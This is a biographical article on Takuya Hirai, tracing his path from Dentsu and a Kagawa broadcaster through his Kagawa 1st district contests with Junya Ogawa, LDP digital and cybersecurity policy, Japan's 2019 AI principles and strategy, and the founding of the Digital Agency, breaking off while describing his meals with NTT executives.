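# Takuya Hirai: career from Dentsu and Kagawa broadcasting to Japan's first Digital Minister and LDP lead on AI

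## Dentsu, Kagawa broadcasting and election to the Diet

Takuya Hirai (平井卓也, born 1958) is a Japanese politician of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed Japan for most of the time since 1955. He has sat in the House of Representatives, the lower house of Japan's parliament, the Diet, since June 2000. In September 2021 he became the first minister to lead the Digital Agency, which runs and coordinates the state's digital systems. By late 2026 he headed the LDP's AI and Digital Society Promotion Headquarters (AI・デジタル社会推進本部). At its first meeting, on 13 October, members heard from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, about cyberattacks that use AI, according to the Japanese news site report *自民党AI・デジタル社会推進本部が初会合 AI使ったサイバー攻撃でアンソロピック幹部から聴取* (春夏冬, 2026).

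After university, Hirai joined the advertising agency Dentsu. He then ran a Kagawa broadcaster that his family owns, and he won a seat in the Diet on his second attempt. The way Japan elects its legislators and the way the LDP assigns them work help explain his later career.

### Elections, ranks of office and the party's policy machine

Japanese voters cast two ballots in House of Representatives elections. One is for a candidate in a single-member district, where the candidate with the most votes wins. The other is for a party, which fills its share of a regional block's seats from a list. Kagawa Prefecture is in the Shikoku block, which has ten districts and elects six more members from party lists, according to *2026 Japanese general election in Shikoku*.

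Hirai's district, Kagawa 1st, is mostly the city of Takamatsu, his home town. In Kagawa Prefecture's 2026 turnout figures, 283,300 of the district's 307,716 electors were in Takamatsu and the rest were in three island towns.

A party may run the same person in a district and on its proportional block list, so a candidate who loses the district can still win a block seat. Independents don't have this option because they aren't on a party list. Parties often give several of these candidates the same place on the list, and the order among them then depends on how close each came to winning their district. This is measured by the *sekihairitsu* (惜敗率), the loser's votes divided by the winner's. In 2009, for example, Hirai had 91,403 votes to the winner's 109,618, a ratio of 83.4%, and he stayed in the Diet.

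Hirai rose through the three ranks of government office that members of the governing party can expect to hold. A parliamentary vice-minister (大臣政務官) is the most junior politician in a ministry, a state minister (副大臣) is the minister's deputy, and a minister (大臣) sits in the cabinet. *HIRAI Takuya*, an official profile by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan from his time in cabinet, dates his appointment as parliamentary vice-minister at the Cabinet Office to November 2005. He became state minister of land, infrastructure, transport and tourism in August 2007, under Shinzo Abe, and kept the job when Yasuo Fukuda formed a cabinet the next month. He first entered the cabinet in October 2018, aged 60.

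Between government posts, ambitious LDP members work in the party's Policy Research Council (政務調査会), whose divisions, committees and headquarters draft party policy and examine government bills. The divisions roughly match the ministries, and the party normally clears a bill in the council before the cabinet sends it to the Diet, so members without a government post can still shape legislation. Hirai became director of the economy, trade and industry division in October 2006, between his first two government posts, and a deputy chair of the council in August 2008. In October 2011, while the LDP was in opposition, he took over the division that covers internal affairs and telecommunications, which also made him the party's shadow minister for that field. He became a deputy chair of the council again in October 2012.

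### Dentsu and Nishinippon Broadcasting

Hirai left Takamatsu Daiichi High School in 1976 and graduated from the Faculty of Foreign Studies at Sophia University, in Tokyo, in March 1980. According to TEAMZ's conference biography, *平井 卓也*, he was in the English department. In April 1980 he joined Dentsu, the advertising agency. The TEAMZ biography is also worded as though he had been a president of Dentsu, which is a mistake. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan lists him only as having joined the company as a new graduate.

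In November 1987, at 29, he became chief executive of Nishinippon Broadcasting (西日本放送) in Kagawa, so he spent at most seven years and seven months in advertising. His official profile lists a starting date for each job but no duties or leaving date. His time at Dentsu may have led to his later posts in LDP publicity and internet media, but the profile doesn't show which accounts he handled or what he learned from them.

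Hirai probably came to run the Kagawa broadcaster more because his family owns it than because of his work at Dentsu. He was 29 and had spent seven years in advertising, and few people with that background get to run a broadcaster they have no tie to. His grandfather, Taro Hirai, and his father, Takushi Hirai, were both politicians before him.

A legislator whose family owns a local station has a conflict of interest whenever the station covers his district. Hirai lost his first election nine years after he took over at his family's station, and he has since lost the district four more times, so owning the station has not guaranteed him victory. The vote counts cannot show whether the conflict ever affected coverage or whether he would have done worse without the station, and answering that would take a study of the broadcasts.

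The Prime Minister's Office lists Hirai as director of Takamatsu Chuo High School from April 1995. In its official election record, Kagawa Prefecture lists his occupation as company executive in 1996 and as chairman of the school's board in 2000, when he won a seat.

### The defeat of 1996 and the win of 2000

The general election of October 1996 was the first under the two-ballot system, which reduced each district to one seat. Until then Kagawa had two districts that elected three members each, so several LDP candidates could win in the same district. In the last election under the old rules, in 1993, Takao Fujimoto of the LDP came first in the district that included Takamatsu, with 77,085 votes.

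Hirai stood against Fujimoto for the New Frontier Party (新進党), then the main opposition party, and lost by 62,612 votes to 55,578. The opposition vote was split, and Fujimoto won with 36% of the total. Mitsuhiro Manabe, who had lost as an LDP candidate in 1993, took 31,501 votes for the new Democratic Party, and Social Democratic and Communist candidates took 22,701 between them.

The New Frontier Party broke up at the end of 1997, and in June 2000 Hirai ran again with no party behind him. This time he beat Fujimoto by 23,513 votes, 85,578 to 62,065. (Some biographical accounts attach the New Frontier label to this win. Kagawa Prefecture lists him under that party in 1996 only, and the Prime Minister's Office has him as an independent in 2000.)

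The most natural explanation for Hirai's win is that he collected much of the non-LDP vote that had been divided four years earlier, although district totals cannot show how individuals switched. The totals do not fit a revolt by LDP voters against Fujimoto, the 69-year-old incumbent, very well. He lost only 547 votes between the two elections, while Hirai gained exactly 30,000. Manabe had moved to the neighbouring district and the Democrats fielded no candidate in Kagawa 1st, so the 31,501 people who had voted for him in 1996 needed another candidate. Turnout also rose, from 60.4% to 64.8%. Some of the available votes clearly went to the Social Democrat, Shigeaki Kato, who more than doubled his total to 27,733.

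Hirai joined the LDP in December 2000, six months after he had run as an independent and unseated its incumbent. He became head of the party's branch for the district the same month. In 2003 he ran there as the LDP candidate, and Fujimoto was no longer on the ballot.

As an independent, Hirai had no place in the LDP's Policy Research Council and very little chance of government office. Every party and government post in his official profile dates from after he joined the party. Membership also gave him access to the LDP's list in the Shikoku block, which he later needed.

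### Every result since 1996

The table compares Hirai's result at each general election with that of his strongest opponent. Figures up to 2024 are from Kagawa Prefecture's official record. For 2026, the four candidates' votes add up to 170,142 valid votes, which is consistent with the prefecture's reported turnout of 174,281 voters.

| Election | Hirai's party | Hirai's votes | Main opponent | Opponent's votes | Hirai's seat |
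|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Oct 1996 | New Frontier | 55,578 | Fujimoto (LDP) | 62,612 | None |
| 25 Jun 2000 | Independent | 85,578 | Fujimoto (LDP) | 62,065 | District |
| 9 Nov 2003 | LDP | 79,298 | Ogawa (Democratic) | 62,939 | District |
| 11 Sep 2005 | LDP | 103,592 | Ogawa (Democratic) | 91,461 | District |
| 30 Aug 2009 | LDP | 91,403 | Ogawa (Democratic) | 109,618 | Shikoku block |
| 16 Dec 2012 | LDP | 84,080 | Ogawa (Democratic) | 63,114 | District |
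| 14 Dec 2014 | LDP | 74,115 | Ogawa (Democratic) | 65,810 | District |
| 22 Oct 2017 | LDP | 81,566 | Ogawa (Party of Hope) | 79,383 | District |
| 31 Oct 2021 | LDP | 70,827 | Ogawa (Constitutional Democratic) | 90,267 | Shikoku block |
| 27 Oct 2024 | LDP | 51,727 | Ogawa (Constitutional Democratic) | 82,549 | Shikoku block |
| 8 Feb 2026 | LDP | 72,408 | Ogawa (Centrist Reform Alliance) | 73,237 | Shikoku block |

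(Another figure for 2021, 70,287, is also in circulation. It looks like a slip of two digits, since the official ratio of 78.463% for that year fits only 70,827.)

### The contest with Junya Ogawa

Since 2003 Hirai has faced the same main opponent, Junya Ogawa, in nine elections. Ogawa, who is thirteen years younger and also from Takamatsu, has stood under four party names as Japan's opposition parties dissolved and regrouped. Hirai has won the district five times and Ogawa four. Across all nine elections, Ogawa has received 718,378 votes and Hirai 709,016.

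Ogawa's first defeat, in 2003, kept him out of the Diet. Since then, whichever of the two lost the district has still won a seat through the block list: Ogawa in 2005, 2012, 2014 and 2017, and Hirai in 2009, 2021, 2024 and 2026. Takamatsu has therefore had both men in parliament without a break since September 2005, and the district result has mattered more to their standing than to whether they kept a seat.

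In 2005 turnout in the district rose from 55% to 69%, and Hirai polled 103,592 votes, still his highest total. Ogawa's vote grew even more, and in 2009, when the Democrats won power, he beat Hirai by 18,215 votes. Hirai, who received 83% as many votes as Ogawa, still got a block seat. The LDP also lost the neighbouring second district that day, where its candidate, Yoshio Kimura, finished with about 72% of the winner's vote. Kagawa Prefecture's record lists no block seat for him.

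Hirai lost his district in August 2009, but a proportional block seat kept him in the Diet, which was important to his later career. The next month he became chair of the LDP's committee on IT strategy, and while the party was in opposition he held several party posts in internet media and telecommunications.

He won the district back in 2012 by nearly 21,000 votes because Ogawa's vote fell much further than his own. Hirai received over 7,000 fewer votes than in the election he had lost, while Ogawa received 46,504 fewer. Turnout was much lower, and a candidate from the new Japan Restoration Party took 20,143 votes. As Ogawa recovered, Hirai's lead shrank to 8,305 in 2014 and 2,183 in 2017. The Communist Party may have contributed to the second drop by not running a candidate in 2017, which left a straight fight between the two men. Its candidate had taken 9,823 votes in 2014, more than Hirai's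 margin of victory.

Hirai lost the October 2021 election by 19,440 votes, less than four weeks after leaving office as Digital Minister. His time as minister had evidently not protected him at home, though the vote totals can't show whether it hurt him. He did much worse in 2024, even with the endorsement of Komeito, then the LDP's coalition partner. He received 51,727 votes, half his 2005 total and less than a third of those cast, and finished 30,822 behind Ogawa.

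He still returned through the block, with a ratio of 62.7%. A low ratio was enough that year. Ryuichi Seto, the LDP candidate in Kagawa's second district, also took a block seat, with only 43.4%. When a party wins most of a region's districts, few of its losing candidates compete for its list places, so a weak local result can be enough if the party's list vote holds up.

In February 2026, Ogawa, now with the Centrist Reform Alliance, finished 829 votes ahead of Hirai. Hirai had gained 20,681 votes on his 2024 total, while Ogawa had lost 9,312. A candidate of the right-wing party Sanseito took 19,364 votes, about twice what the party received in 2024. It is plausible that enough of those voters would otherwise have chosen Hirai for him to overtake Ogawa, but the vote count cannot confirm this.

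Hirai lost his district in 2026 with nearly 99% of the winner's vote, which left him well placed to win a seat from the LDP's list in the Shikoku block. The LDP won eight of Shikoku's ten districts, so at most one other LDP district candidate there lost. He took a block seat for the third election in a row and began his tenth term. He has been a list member in every party post he has held since the end of 2021, including his post at the AI headquarters.

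## Party work on the internet and information technology, 2000–2020

Hirai's official profile lists only one post for his first five years in the LDP, head of his constituency branch. In November 2005 he took his first government job, as parliamentary vice-minister at the Cabinet Office, where, according to TEAMZ, he was in charge of IT. His next government job, at the land and transport ministry in 2007, had no obvious link to technology, and he began to specialise in it only after the LDP lost power in August 2009.

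The following month the party gave him two jobs. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan lists him from September 2009 as director of the LDP's publicity and strategies division and chair of its special committee on IT strategy. The timing suggests how someone from advertising and broadcasting became the party's digital specialist. In opposition, the LDP no longer had ministries to draft its policy or the news coverage a government gets, so it needed people who could handle both policy and publicity. It also had far fewer people to choose from, having fallen from about 300 lower house seats to 119. Hirai had lost his district but remained in the lower house, and he had already held an IT brief.

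### Publicity posts and the 2013 election law

In September 2010 Hirai became director of the LDP's Internet Media Division. Japanese parties could then use the internet freely except during the official campaign period before an election. During that period, the election law tightly limited the written material candidates could distribute, and the authorities counted web pages and emails as written material, so candidates stopped updating their sites when a campaign opened. The new division could therefore build an online audience for the party between elections, but could not use the internet to ask for votes during a campaign.

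The Diet lifted the ban on online campaigning on 19 April 2013, when the upper house unanimously passed the bill, according to Akashi Sugiyama's *「第1回ネット選挙」-2013年参議院選挙-の実証的研究* (杉山, 2014). Parties, candidates and voters could now campaign on websites and social media, but voters still could not send campaign emails. The first national election under the new rules was the upper house election of 21 July 2013.

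The law made Hirai's field much more valuable to the party, which could now use an online following in the final days before a vote. There is little reason to credit him with the law. Every party voted for it, and he was then chairing the lower house's Committee on Cabinet, which handles the Cabinet Office's business, not election law.

He returned to publicity in September 2015 as acting chair of the Public Relations Headquarters. In August 2016 he became director-general of the party's Information Research Bureau, and a year later he became chair of the Public Relations Headquarters. He was therefore in charge of LDP publicity when Shinzo Abe called a general election for October 2017. The party won easily, but the main opposition party had split only weeks earlier, so the result is poor evidence of how well the publicity worked.

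### The committee on IT strategy

Hirai worked on policy mainly through the LDP's special committee on IT strategy (IT戦略特命委員会). The party reappointed him as committee chair in October 2013, when it was back in government. The committee had no power to make law. It heard from outsiders, wrote proposals and tried to get the government to adopt them.

Hirai (2014) described the committee's structure in *Japan's Cybersecurity Policy*, a set of slides for foreign journalists. The main committee had four subcommittees, which covered the government's computer systems, electronic payments, how members should use electronic devices in the Diet, and My Number, the identification number that the state assigns to each resident. The main committee itself worked on what Japan should look like as an advanced IT nation in 2020. It started from a declaration that the Abe government had issued in June 2013,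 and it intended its proposals to inform the government's policy.

Hirai named 20 participants in the main committee's hearings and nine in the payments subcommittee's. Of these 29, 27 were companies, including Hitachi, Fujitsu, NEC, Amazon, Microsoft, Toyota, Visa and PayPal. The other two were professors, Jun Murai of Keio University and Hiroshi Harada of Kyoto University. Neither list included a consumer group, privacy organisation or local government. The companies knew the technology, but they also had an interest in what the committee recommended. Several sold computer systems to the state, and the cost of those systems was one of the subjects the committee was studying.

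From 2010 the LDP issued its proposals in a series named *Digital Nippon*. The 2011 edition dealt with reconstruction after that year's earthquake and tsunami. In the 2013 edition, the party promised to take back Japan with information technology, reworking the slogan of its winning 2012 election campaign. The party also made separate recommendations on information security in 2011, 2012 and 2014.

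*Digital Nippon 2014* treated the 2020 Tokyo Olympics as a deadline and a showcase. It described visitors topping up electronic money on the plane, using a "Super ID" for wireless internet, trains and shopping, and carrying folding fans with chips that would serve as tickets. Its less eye-catching proposals for residents have mattered more. The party wanted people to deal with the state in one place, with a single card, and government and business to share a system for proving identity. It also called for tighter control of the state's IT spending and for local governments to move to cloud services.

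Hirai's background in advertising shows more clearly in the presentation than in the policies. In his slides, he compared the growth in mobile data speeds to the jump from a crawling baby to a jumbo jet, and pointed out that an iPhone 5 could calculate faster than Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. The slogan for the Olympics was three Japanese words that begin with the same sound, *omoiyari*, *omotenashi* and *osekkai*. The English slides translate them as consideration, hospitality and caring, although *osekkai* usually means meddling.

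### From a party proposal to the Cybersecurity Basic Act

The Basic Act on Cybersecurity of 2014 is the law from this period most clearly connected to Hirai. In Japan, a basic act (基本法) sets out principles and duties for a whole field and leaves most detailed rules to other laws. This one also created a new body at the centre of government.

Japan already had a cybersecurity organisation. Keiichiro Seki (2015), in *サイバーセキュリティ基本法の成立とその影響*, dates the National Information Security Center, a unit of the Cabinet Secretariat, to April 2005 and the ministerial council above it to May 2005. A team began monitoring government networks around the clock in 2008. According to Hirai, the weakness was that neither the council nor the centre had legal status and that ministries did not cooperate enough with one another.

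In February 2014 his committee examined material on cyberattacks abroad. A three-week attack in 2007 had knocked out online banking and government portals in Estonia, and in 2013 attackers had disabled tens of thousands of computers and servers at South Korean banks and broadcasters. The committee also studied the London Olympics, whose website had received about 200 million malicious requests.

A joint conference of the LDP on cybersecurity then issued a proposal on 10 April. (The English slides give the year as 2013, but this must be a slip for 2014, because the proposal mentions preparations for the Tokyo Olympics and Tokyo did not win the Games until September 2013.) It called for a basic act, to be introduced by members of the Diet because the matter was urgent. Most Japanese laws start as cabinet bills, which the ministries have to agree on before the Diet sees them. Here the ministries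 would have been negotiating over a body with the power to audit them, so a member's bill probably avoided a good deal of delay.

By October 2014 the bill contained nearly everything the party had asked for in April:

| Party proposal, April 2014 | Bill as Hirai presented it, October 2014 |
|---|---|
| A command body with a basis in law | A Cybersecurity Strategy Headquarters under the chief cabinet secretary |
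| Power to write a national strategy | The headquarters drafts the strategy and the prime minister seeks a cabinet decision on it |
| Common security standards for ministries | The headquarters writes the standards and audits ministries against them |
| A say in budgets | The headquarters writes guidelines for ministries' budget estimates |
| Power to investigate incidents | The headquarters evaluates the response to major incidents, including their cause |
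| A law to strengthen the security centre | The government is to arrange the centre's legal footing later |

Ministries would also have to give the headquarters information and report what they had done about its advice. Local governments would only have to try to meet its requests.

The act became law on 12 November 2014, seven months after the party's proposal. Its structure follows the bill that Hirai had presented five weeks earlier. The table of contents in Japanese Law Translation's *The Basic Act on Cybersecurity* (2014) has the same four parts as his outline, and both have eleven items under general provisions and eleven under basic policy, though individual clauses may have changed. The headquarters opened in January 2015, a few months before the fiscal year in which the party had hoped it would start work.

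Foreign Press Center Japan's *Japanese Cybersecurity* (2014), the invitation to Hirai's October briefing, described him as the person who drafted the bill. This may overstate his role, since organisers tend to be generous to their speakers and members of the Diet normally rely on legislative staff for the wording of a bill. In his slides, Hirai credited the April proposal to the party's joint conference and did not claim to have written the text. The slides do show that he chaired the committee that assembled much of the case for the law, and that he was explaining the bill in public while the Diet was considering it. He can reasonably be called one of the act's main sponsors within the LDP.

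Hirai used both strong and weak evidence to argue for the law. The most prominent number in the invitation was 5.08 million illegal access attempts on government agencies in the 2013 fiscal year, about five times as many as the year before. In his slides, Hirai defined this figure more cautiously, as events on government sensors that officials could not confirm as normal traffic. Much of that was probably automated scanning. The monitoring team's alerts fell by about a fifth over the same year, to 139. His better evidence was the break-ins since 2011 at the House of Representatives, Japan's space agency and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which builds weapons for the Japanese military.

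Those break-ins also point to a gap in the original 2014 act, under which the state monitored only the networks of ministries and other government organs. The space agency and two nuclear bodies on Hirai's list were public corporations that the state had set up to run at arm's length. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's outlines of the bills, an amendment in 2016 extended monitoring to such corporations, and another in 2018 created a council in which ministries could work with local governments, infrastructure companies and universities. Hirai had argued in 2014 that the internet had made security a problem for every industry, a view the law began to reflect only with these two amendments.

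### The data act of 2016

In December 2016 the Diet passed another member-sponsored bill in his field, the Basic Act on the Advancement of Public and Private Sector Data Utilization (官民データ活用推進基本法). It gave the state, local governments and businesses responsibilities for making better use of data, to help ease problems such as population ageing. Hirai headed the LDP's Information Research Bureau that year, but this does not show that he contributed to the act, and the party's later history of data policy does not name him in connection with it.

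The Liberal Democratic Party's *デジタル・ニッポン 2024* (2024) described the data act as no more than a basic act and concluded that Japan had no data strategy until June 2021, four and a half years after the act. Hirai headed the party body that published this assessment and signed the foreword. The cybersecurity act had created an organisation to write a strategy and check on ministries, but in the party's judgement the data act produced nothing comparable.

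### Unfinished business in 2020

Hirai left the party's committees for the cabinet in October 2018. A year later he was back as chair of the LDP's Digital Nation Special Committee, and he held that post when the pandemic reached Japan. The pandemic exposed problems that the party had been writing about for years. National and local governments shared too little information, and the state lacked the basic data to pay benefits quickly, as the LDP later acknowledged.

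The 2014 proposals had addressed much of this. After 2021 the Digital Agency took up their ideas for one-stop services, a single card, cloud systems for local government and firmer control over the state's IT spending. Progress has been slow. By May 2024 the state had issued about 99 million My Number cards, enough for 79% of the population, but the party was still pressing the government to merge driving licences into the card and to make its electronic certificate work on iPhones.

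The Digital Agency differed from the 2014 plans mainly in who would run the systems. Under the arrangement Hirai presented in 2014, ministries kept their own systems. An IT strategy headquarters set the direction and passed budget and implementation policy for cross-ministry projects to the government's chief information officer. The cybersecurity headquarters wrote standards and audited compliance. Both headquarters existed to coordinate ministries. The Digital Agency would have its own staff and budget and build and operate some of the systems itself.

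## Cabinet office and the creation of the Digital Agency, 2018–2021

Hirai served in the cabinet twice. From October 2018 to September 2019, under Shinzo Abe, he held five portfolios: information technology, science and technology, space, intellectual property and "Cool Japan", the government's programme for promoting Japanese culture abroad. From September 2020 to October 2021, under Yoshihide Suga, his main job was to create the Digital Agency. (The Prime Minister's Office of Japan dates the second appointment to October 2020, but Suga formed his cabinet on 16 September.)

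Hirai had no ministry of his own until the last month of his second term. He relied on staff in the Cabinet Office and the Cabinet Secretariat, which coordinate the ministries, and most plans in his fields needed the agreement of ministers with bigger budgets.

### Online procedures and central IT budgets

The main law of his first term was the Digital Procedures Act (デジタル手続法). The Diet passed it on 24 May 2019 and it took effect that December, according to Toshihiro Enami (2020), in *デジタル手続法で変わる企業実務*. The act requires national bodies, as a rule, to accept applications and issue decisions online. Local governments, which handle much of the paperwork residents deal with, are only required to try to do so.

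The act has three principles. "Digital first" means a procedure runs online from start to finish, including identity checks and fees. "Once only" means people do not have to give the state the same information twice. "Connected one-stop" means they can complete several procedures in one place, including those of private companies. In a paper of 31 May 2019, Hirai gave examples of documents that applicants would no longer attach. Officials would look up registry certificates themselves, and an electronic signature would replace paper proof of identity.

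The same bill changed the rules for My Number cards. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's outline, it would let the roughly 1.35 million Japanese citizens living abroad use the cards, which until then stopped working when their holders moved overseas. The government also planned to keep old residence records for 150 years instead of five and to let clinics check a patient's card without a PIN.

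Few people could benefit at first, because only 12.2% of the population had a card in December 2018, up from 10.2% a year earlier. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business lobby, cited these figures in a February 2019 paper that also thanked Hirai for his efforts. Only 6% of the procedures that laws require between private parties, such as employment and insurance paperwork, could be done online. The lobby wanted all necessary procedures of this kind online, with the Cabinet Secretariat in charge of the changes so that ministries could not stall them. It got a weaker rule, which allowed online versions where the government saw no obstacle.

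Hirai was the minister responsible for the act, which carried out ideas his party committee had been promoting since 2014. This makes it the clearest legislative result of his first term, though as a cabinet bill it also needed the ministries' consent.

He also worked on how the state buys computer systems. According to a Cabinet Office paper from February 2019, each ministry requested its own budget and ran its own tenders, so the state paid for overlapping systems and got no bulk discounts. Some systems were so complex that only one company bid, and most ministries had too few staff with experience of buying technology.

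In December 2018 Abe called for an urgent study of central IT budgets and purchasing. The next month Suga, then chief cabinet secretary, told Hirai to draw up a plan for the Cabinet Secretariat to manage projects from budget request to spending. The two men thus began work on what became the Digital Agency's central purpose 20 months before Suga became prime minister. In May 2019 Hirai still described the arrangement as under study, and he left office that September.

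### The AI principles and AI Strategy 2019

The earliest AI policies connected with Hirai's office also date from 2019, when the government adopted a set of principles in March and a strategy in June. The government already had an AI technology strategy from 2017, and experts had started work on the principles before he took office.

The Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* rests on three values: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Its drafters declined to define AI strictly and applied the principles to "highly complex information systems in general". They set out seven:

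| Principle | Main content |
|---|---|
| Human-centric | AI must not infringe human rights. People decide how to use it, and those who develop, supply and use it answer for the consequences. |
| Education | Everyone should be able to learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science, including how data can be biased. |
| Privacy | Personal data needs protection in line with its sensitivity, and people should have a real part in managing their own. |
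| Security | Society should research and manage AI's risks and avoid depending on one system or a few. |
| Fair competition | Countries and companies with a dominant position in AI should not use it to collect data or compete unfairly. |
| Fairness, accountability and transparency | AI should not discriminate. People should get suitable explanations of when it is in use, where its data came from and how operators check the results. |
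| Innovation | Researchers should cooperate across borders and share data and computing power, and the government should remove rules that get in the way. |

The principles called for research on risk because AI could fail in rare situations or under deliberate attack, but they created no regulator, penalties or required tests. Developers were to write and follow their own rules, and Japan was to seek international agreement within a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework". Hirai's slides of March 2019 named the G20 summit in Osaka as a place to promote the principles. The G20 adopted AI principles that June, but it took them from the OECD, so Japan's text influenced them indirectly at most.

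In the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *ＡＩ戦略 2019* (2019), ministers acknowledged that Japan was behind American and Chinese companies. They set four goals: to train and attract people with AI skills, to lead in applying AI to physical industries such as farming and medicine, to develop technology for a diverse and sustainable society, and to build international research networks. They also aimed to match American, German and French labour productivity in about ten years, which would require Japan's to grow by more than 6% a year in nominal terms.

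Most of the numerical targets were for education and were set for 2025. Every year, about a million pupils leaving high school and 500,000 students leaving universities and technical colleges were to learn the basics, and 250,000 of those students were to be able to apply AI in their own subjects. The state would also offer training to a million working adults a year and produce 2,000 experts, 100 of them world-class. Some of these figures had little to do with demand for AI skills. The council based the 2,000 on the number of Japanese companies with at least ¥1 billion in capital, about 6,000, and the 100 on a count of about 500 industries.

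The strategy gave each measure a responsible ministry and a date, which made it easier to act on than the principles. Its education chapter took up 13 pages and its ethics chapter about one. Hirai's summary slides, *ＡＩ戦略 2019（案） (平井, 2019)*, did illustrate one ethical problem, a hiring system that makes bad decisions because it learned from records of mostly male recruits.

Hirai presented both documents and got the experts' proposals through the government, but he did not write them. A chart of the process in his March slides shows the chief cabinet secretary chairing the ministerial council, with Hirai, the science minister, as his deputy and the experts below them. Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo chaired the 25-member group on the principles, which included a law professor and people from Toyota, Hitachi, NEC and the Japan Medical Association. Yuichiro Anzai chaired a smaller group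 on the strategy. When the government's top science council took up AI training on 18 April 2019, it had two agenda items and met for 28 minutes, according to its minutes, so ministers can't have rewritten much.

Schools carried out several of the strategy's measures, with the education ministry doing most of the work. A compulsory high-school course called Information I began in 2022, and the subject entered the national university entrance test in January 2025. In *AI実装に向けた政策提言 (2020)*, the Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, praised the strategy's high aims but found too little in it to change what companies invested in. The association wanted laws on AI and data and a target for the size of the AI industry, on the order of ¥100 trillion. Its members stood to gain from these measures, but its criticism was valid, because the strategy's firmest targets were for training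 people and it had no comparable figures for how much AI companies should use.

### Suga's order and the pandemic

Suga made the Digital Agency one of his first promises as prime minister, and the pandemic had given him a reason to create it. In spring 2020 the state paid every resident ¥100,000. People with a My Number card could apply online, but municipal staff often had to check their applications against local records by hand, and some cities asked residents to apply on paper instead. In the first months of the pandemic, doctors reported new infections by fax. Later, the health ministry's contact-tracing app failed to warn Android users for about four months before the ministry disclosed the fault in February 2021.

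These failures had different causes. The state had no bank account numbers for most residents, local governments ran separate systems, and the health ministry struggled to supervise the companies that built its app. To help with all of them, a new agency would need authority over data, systems and purchasing, a much wider remit than putting forms online.

Suga told ministers in September 2020 that he wanted a basic policy by the end of the year and bills in the next Diet session. The cabinet approved the policy on 25 December. Under it, the Digital Agency would open on 1 September 2021, have about 500 staff and oversee the state's information systems. The cabinet sent the bills to the Diet in February 2021.

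The Diet passed six laws on 12 May, with votes from the ruling parties and some others, as DINF (2021), a Japanese disability information site, reported. They did the following:

- The Basic Act on the Formation of a Digital Society replaced the IT Basic Act of 2000. It set out the duties of the state, local governments and businesses and required a national priority plan, according to Westlaw Japan's summary.
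- The Digital Agency Establishment Act created the agency.
- A third act amended many existing laws. It merged Japan's privacy laws, as Sekiguchi (2021), in *Japan legislates wide-range digitalization bills in move to bring government online*, reported, and cut back demands for personal seals on documents.
- A fourth act lets residents register a bank account for public benefits, which answered the problem with the ¥100,000 payments.
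- A fifth act lets people link several accounts to their My Number at once, so that relatives can trace the money after a death or disaster.
- The last act requires local governments to use standard systems for their main work.

The government's overview of the laws shows that both acts on bank accounts depend on consent. A compulsory register would have made emergency payments faster and helped them reach more people, but it would have given the state a list of everyone's accounts when many Japanese people already distrusted My Number. The voluntary version was easier to pass but left the state without account details for anyone who did not sign up.

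### What the agency could make other ministries do

The establishment act places the agency directly in the cabinet, with the prime minister as its formal head and the Digital Minister running it. This was meant to put the agency above the rivalry between ministries, and it gave the Digital Minister a power that Hirai had lacked as IT minister. He could formally recommend that other ministers make changes. The act obliges them to give these recommendations full respect, but not to comply.

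The agency's control over money matters more. It builds and runs the systems that many ministries share, works with ministries on important systems in their own fields, and leaves the rest to them under common standards. It requests the budget for a growing share of these systems in one block, then passes money on to the ministries for their own projects. A ministry that ignores its advice therefore risks trouble with its next system. Hirai had begun to draw up this arrangement in 2019, and it now has a law and a permanent staff behind it.

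When the agency opened, about 130 of its roughly 600 staff came from the private sector. Many of them worked part-time, often from home, and kept their company jobs. Hirai and his officials wanted engineers and designers who would not take an ordinary civil service post, and in 2019 the Cabinet Office had identified the lack of such people as a weakness. The agency's top official, Yoko Ishikura, an emeritus professor at Hitotsubashi University, was also an outsider.

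This way of hiring risks conflicts of interest, because the companies that can lend the state skilled staff are often the ones that want its contracts. On 25 August 2021, a week before the agency opened, a panel met to decide which companies the agency should exclude from its tenders. According to the panel's minutes, the draft rules covered a restricted company's subsidiaries but not its looser affiliates, and one member warned that bidders would look for loopholes.

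The agency opened on 1 September 2021, less than a year after Suga took office. Hirai, who had been minister in charge of digital reform (デジタル改革担当大臣) since September 2020, became the first Digital Minister (デジタル大臣), a post the new act had created. Two days later Suga announced that he would not seek another term as party leader. Suga and Hirai left office on 4 October, after Hirai had been Digital Minister for 33 days. Hirai lost his district later that month.

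### The Olympic health app

Hirai spent much of his last summer in office answering for his conduct towards two large technology suppliers to the government. The first was NEC, one of the companies building a smartphone app to monitor the health of foreign visitors to the Tokyo Olympics.

At a meeting on 7 April 2021, Hirai told senior officials that they "would be better off threatening" the joint venture to bring down the cost, The Japan Times (2021) reported. On a recording of the meeting, he also said he would "never place an order with NEC", according to a Kyodo News report relayed by the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. When the remarks came out in June, Hirai admitted to them at a news conference and called them inappropriate. He said he had been determined not to waste taxpayers' money.

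*調査報告書* (2021), an investigation by Toshiya Natori and three other lawyers, found that the state's contract fell from ¥7.315 billion to ¥3.848 billion, a cut of 47%, and that NEC's payment for a face-recognition system fell to zero. The organisers had barred spectators from abroad in March 2021, which was a good reason to buy a smaller system, so the size of the cut isn't evidence that threats were needed to get it.

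Natori and colleagues found that Hirai had not helped choose the contractors, but they thought he should have asked his officials for reports on the project sooner. Hirai had commissioned the investigation, which limits its independence, although the lawyers criticised him. A member of the panel on tender rules inferred from their report that an employee on loan from a company had probably not known the procurement rules. The new agency was about to hire many more people from companies.

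His defence about public money is weaker because he was not an ordinary customer. Five weeks after the meeting, the Diet gave his future agency substantial influence over government IT contracts. His threat to shut a company out was therefore much more serious than one from the officials managing the app, and acting on it would have punished NEC in later tenders for reasons unrelated to the quality of its bids.

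### The meals with NTT

The second case involved the telecommunications company NTT, whose executives took Hirai to expensive meals on 2 October and 4 December 2020, the first 16 days after he joined Suga's cabinet. The weekly *Shukan Bunshun* reported in June 2021 that NTT's chief executive, Jun Sawada, had been among the hosts at a restaurant in the Azabu district of Tokyo.

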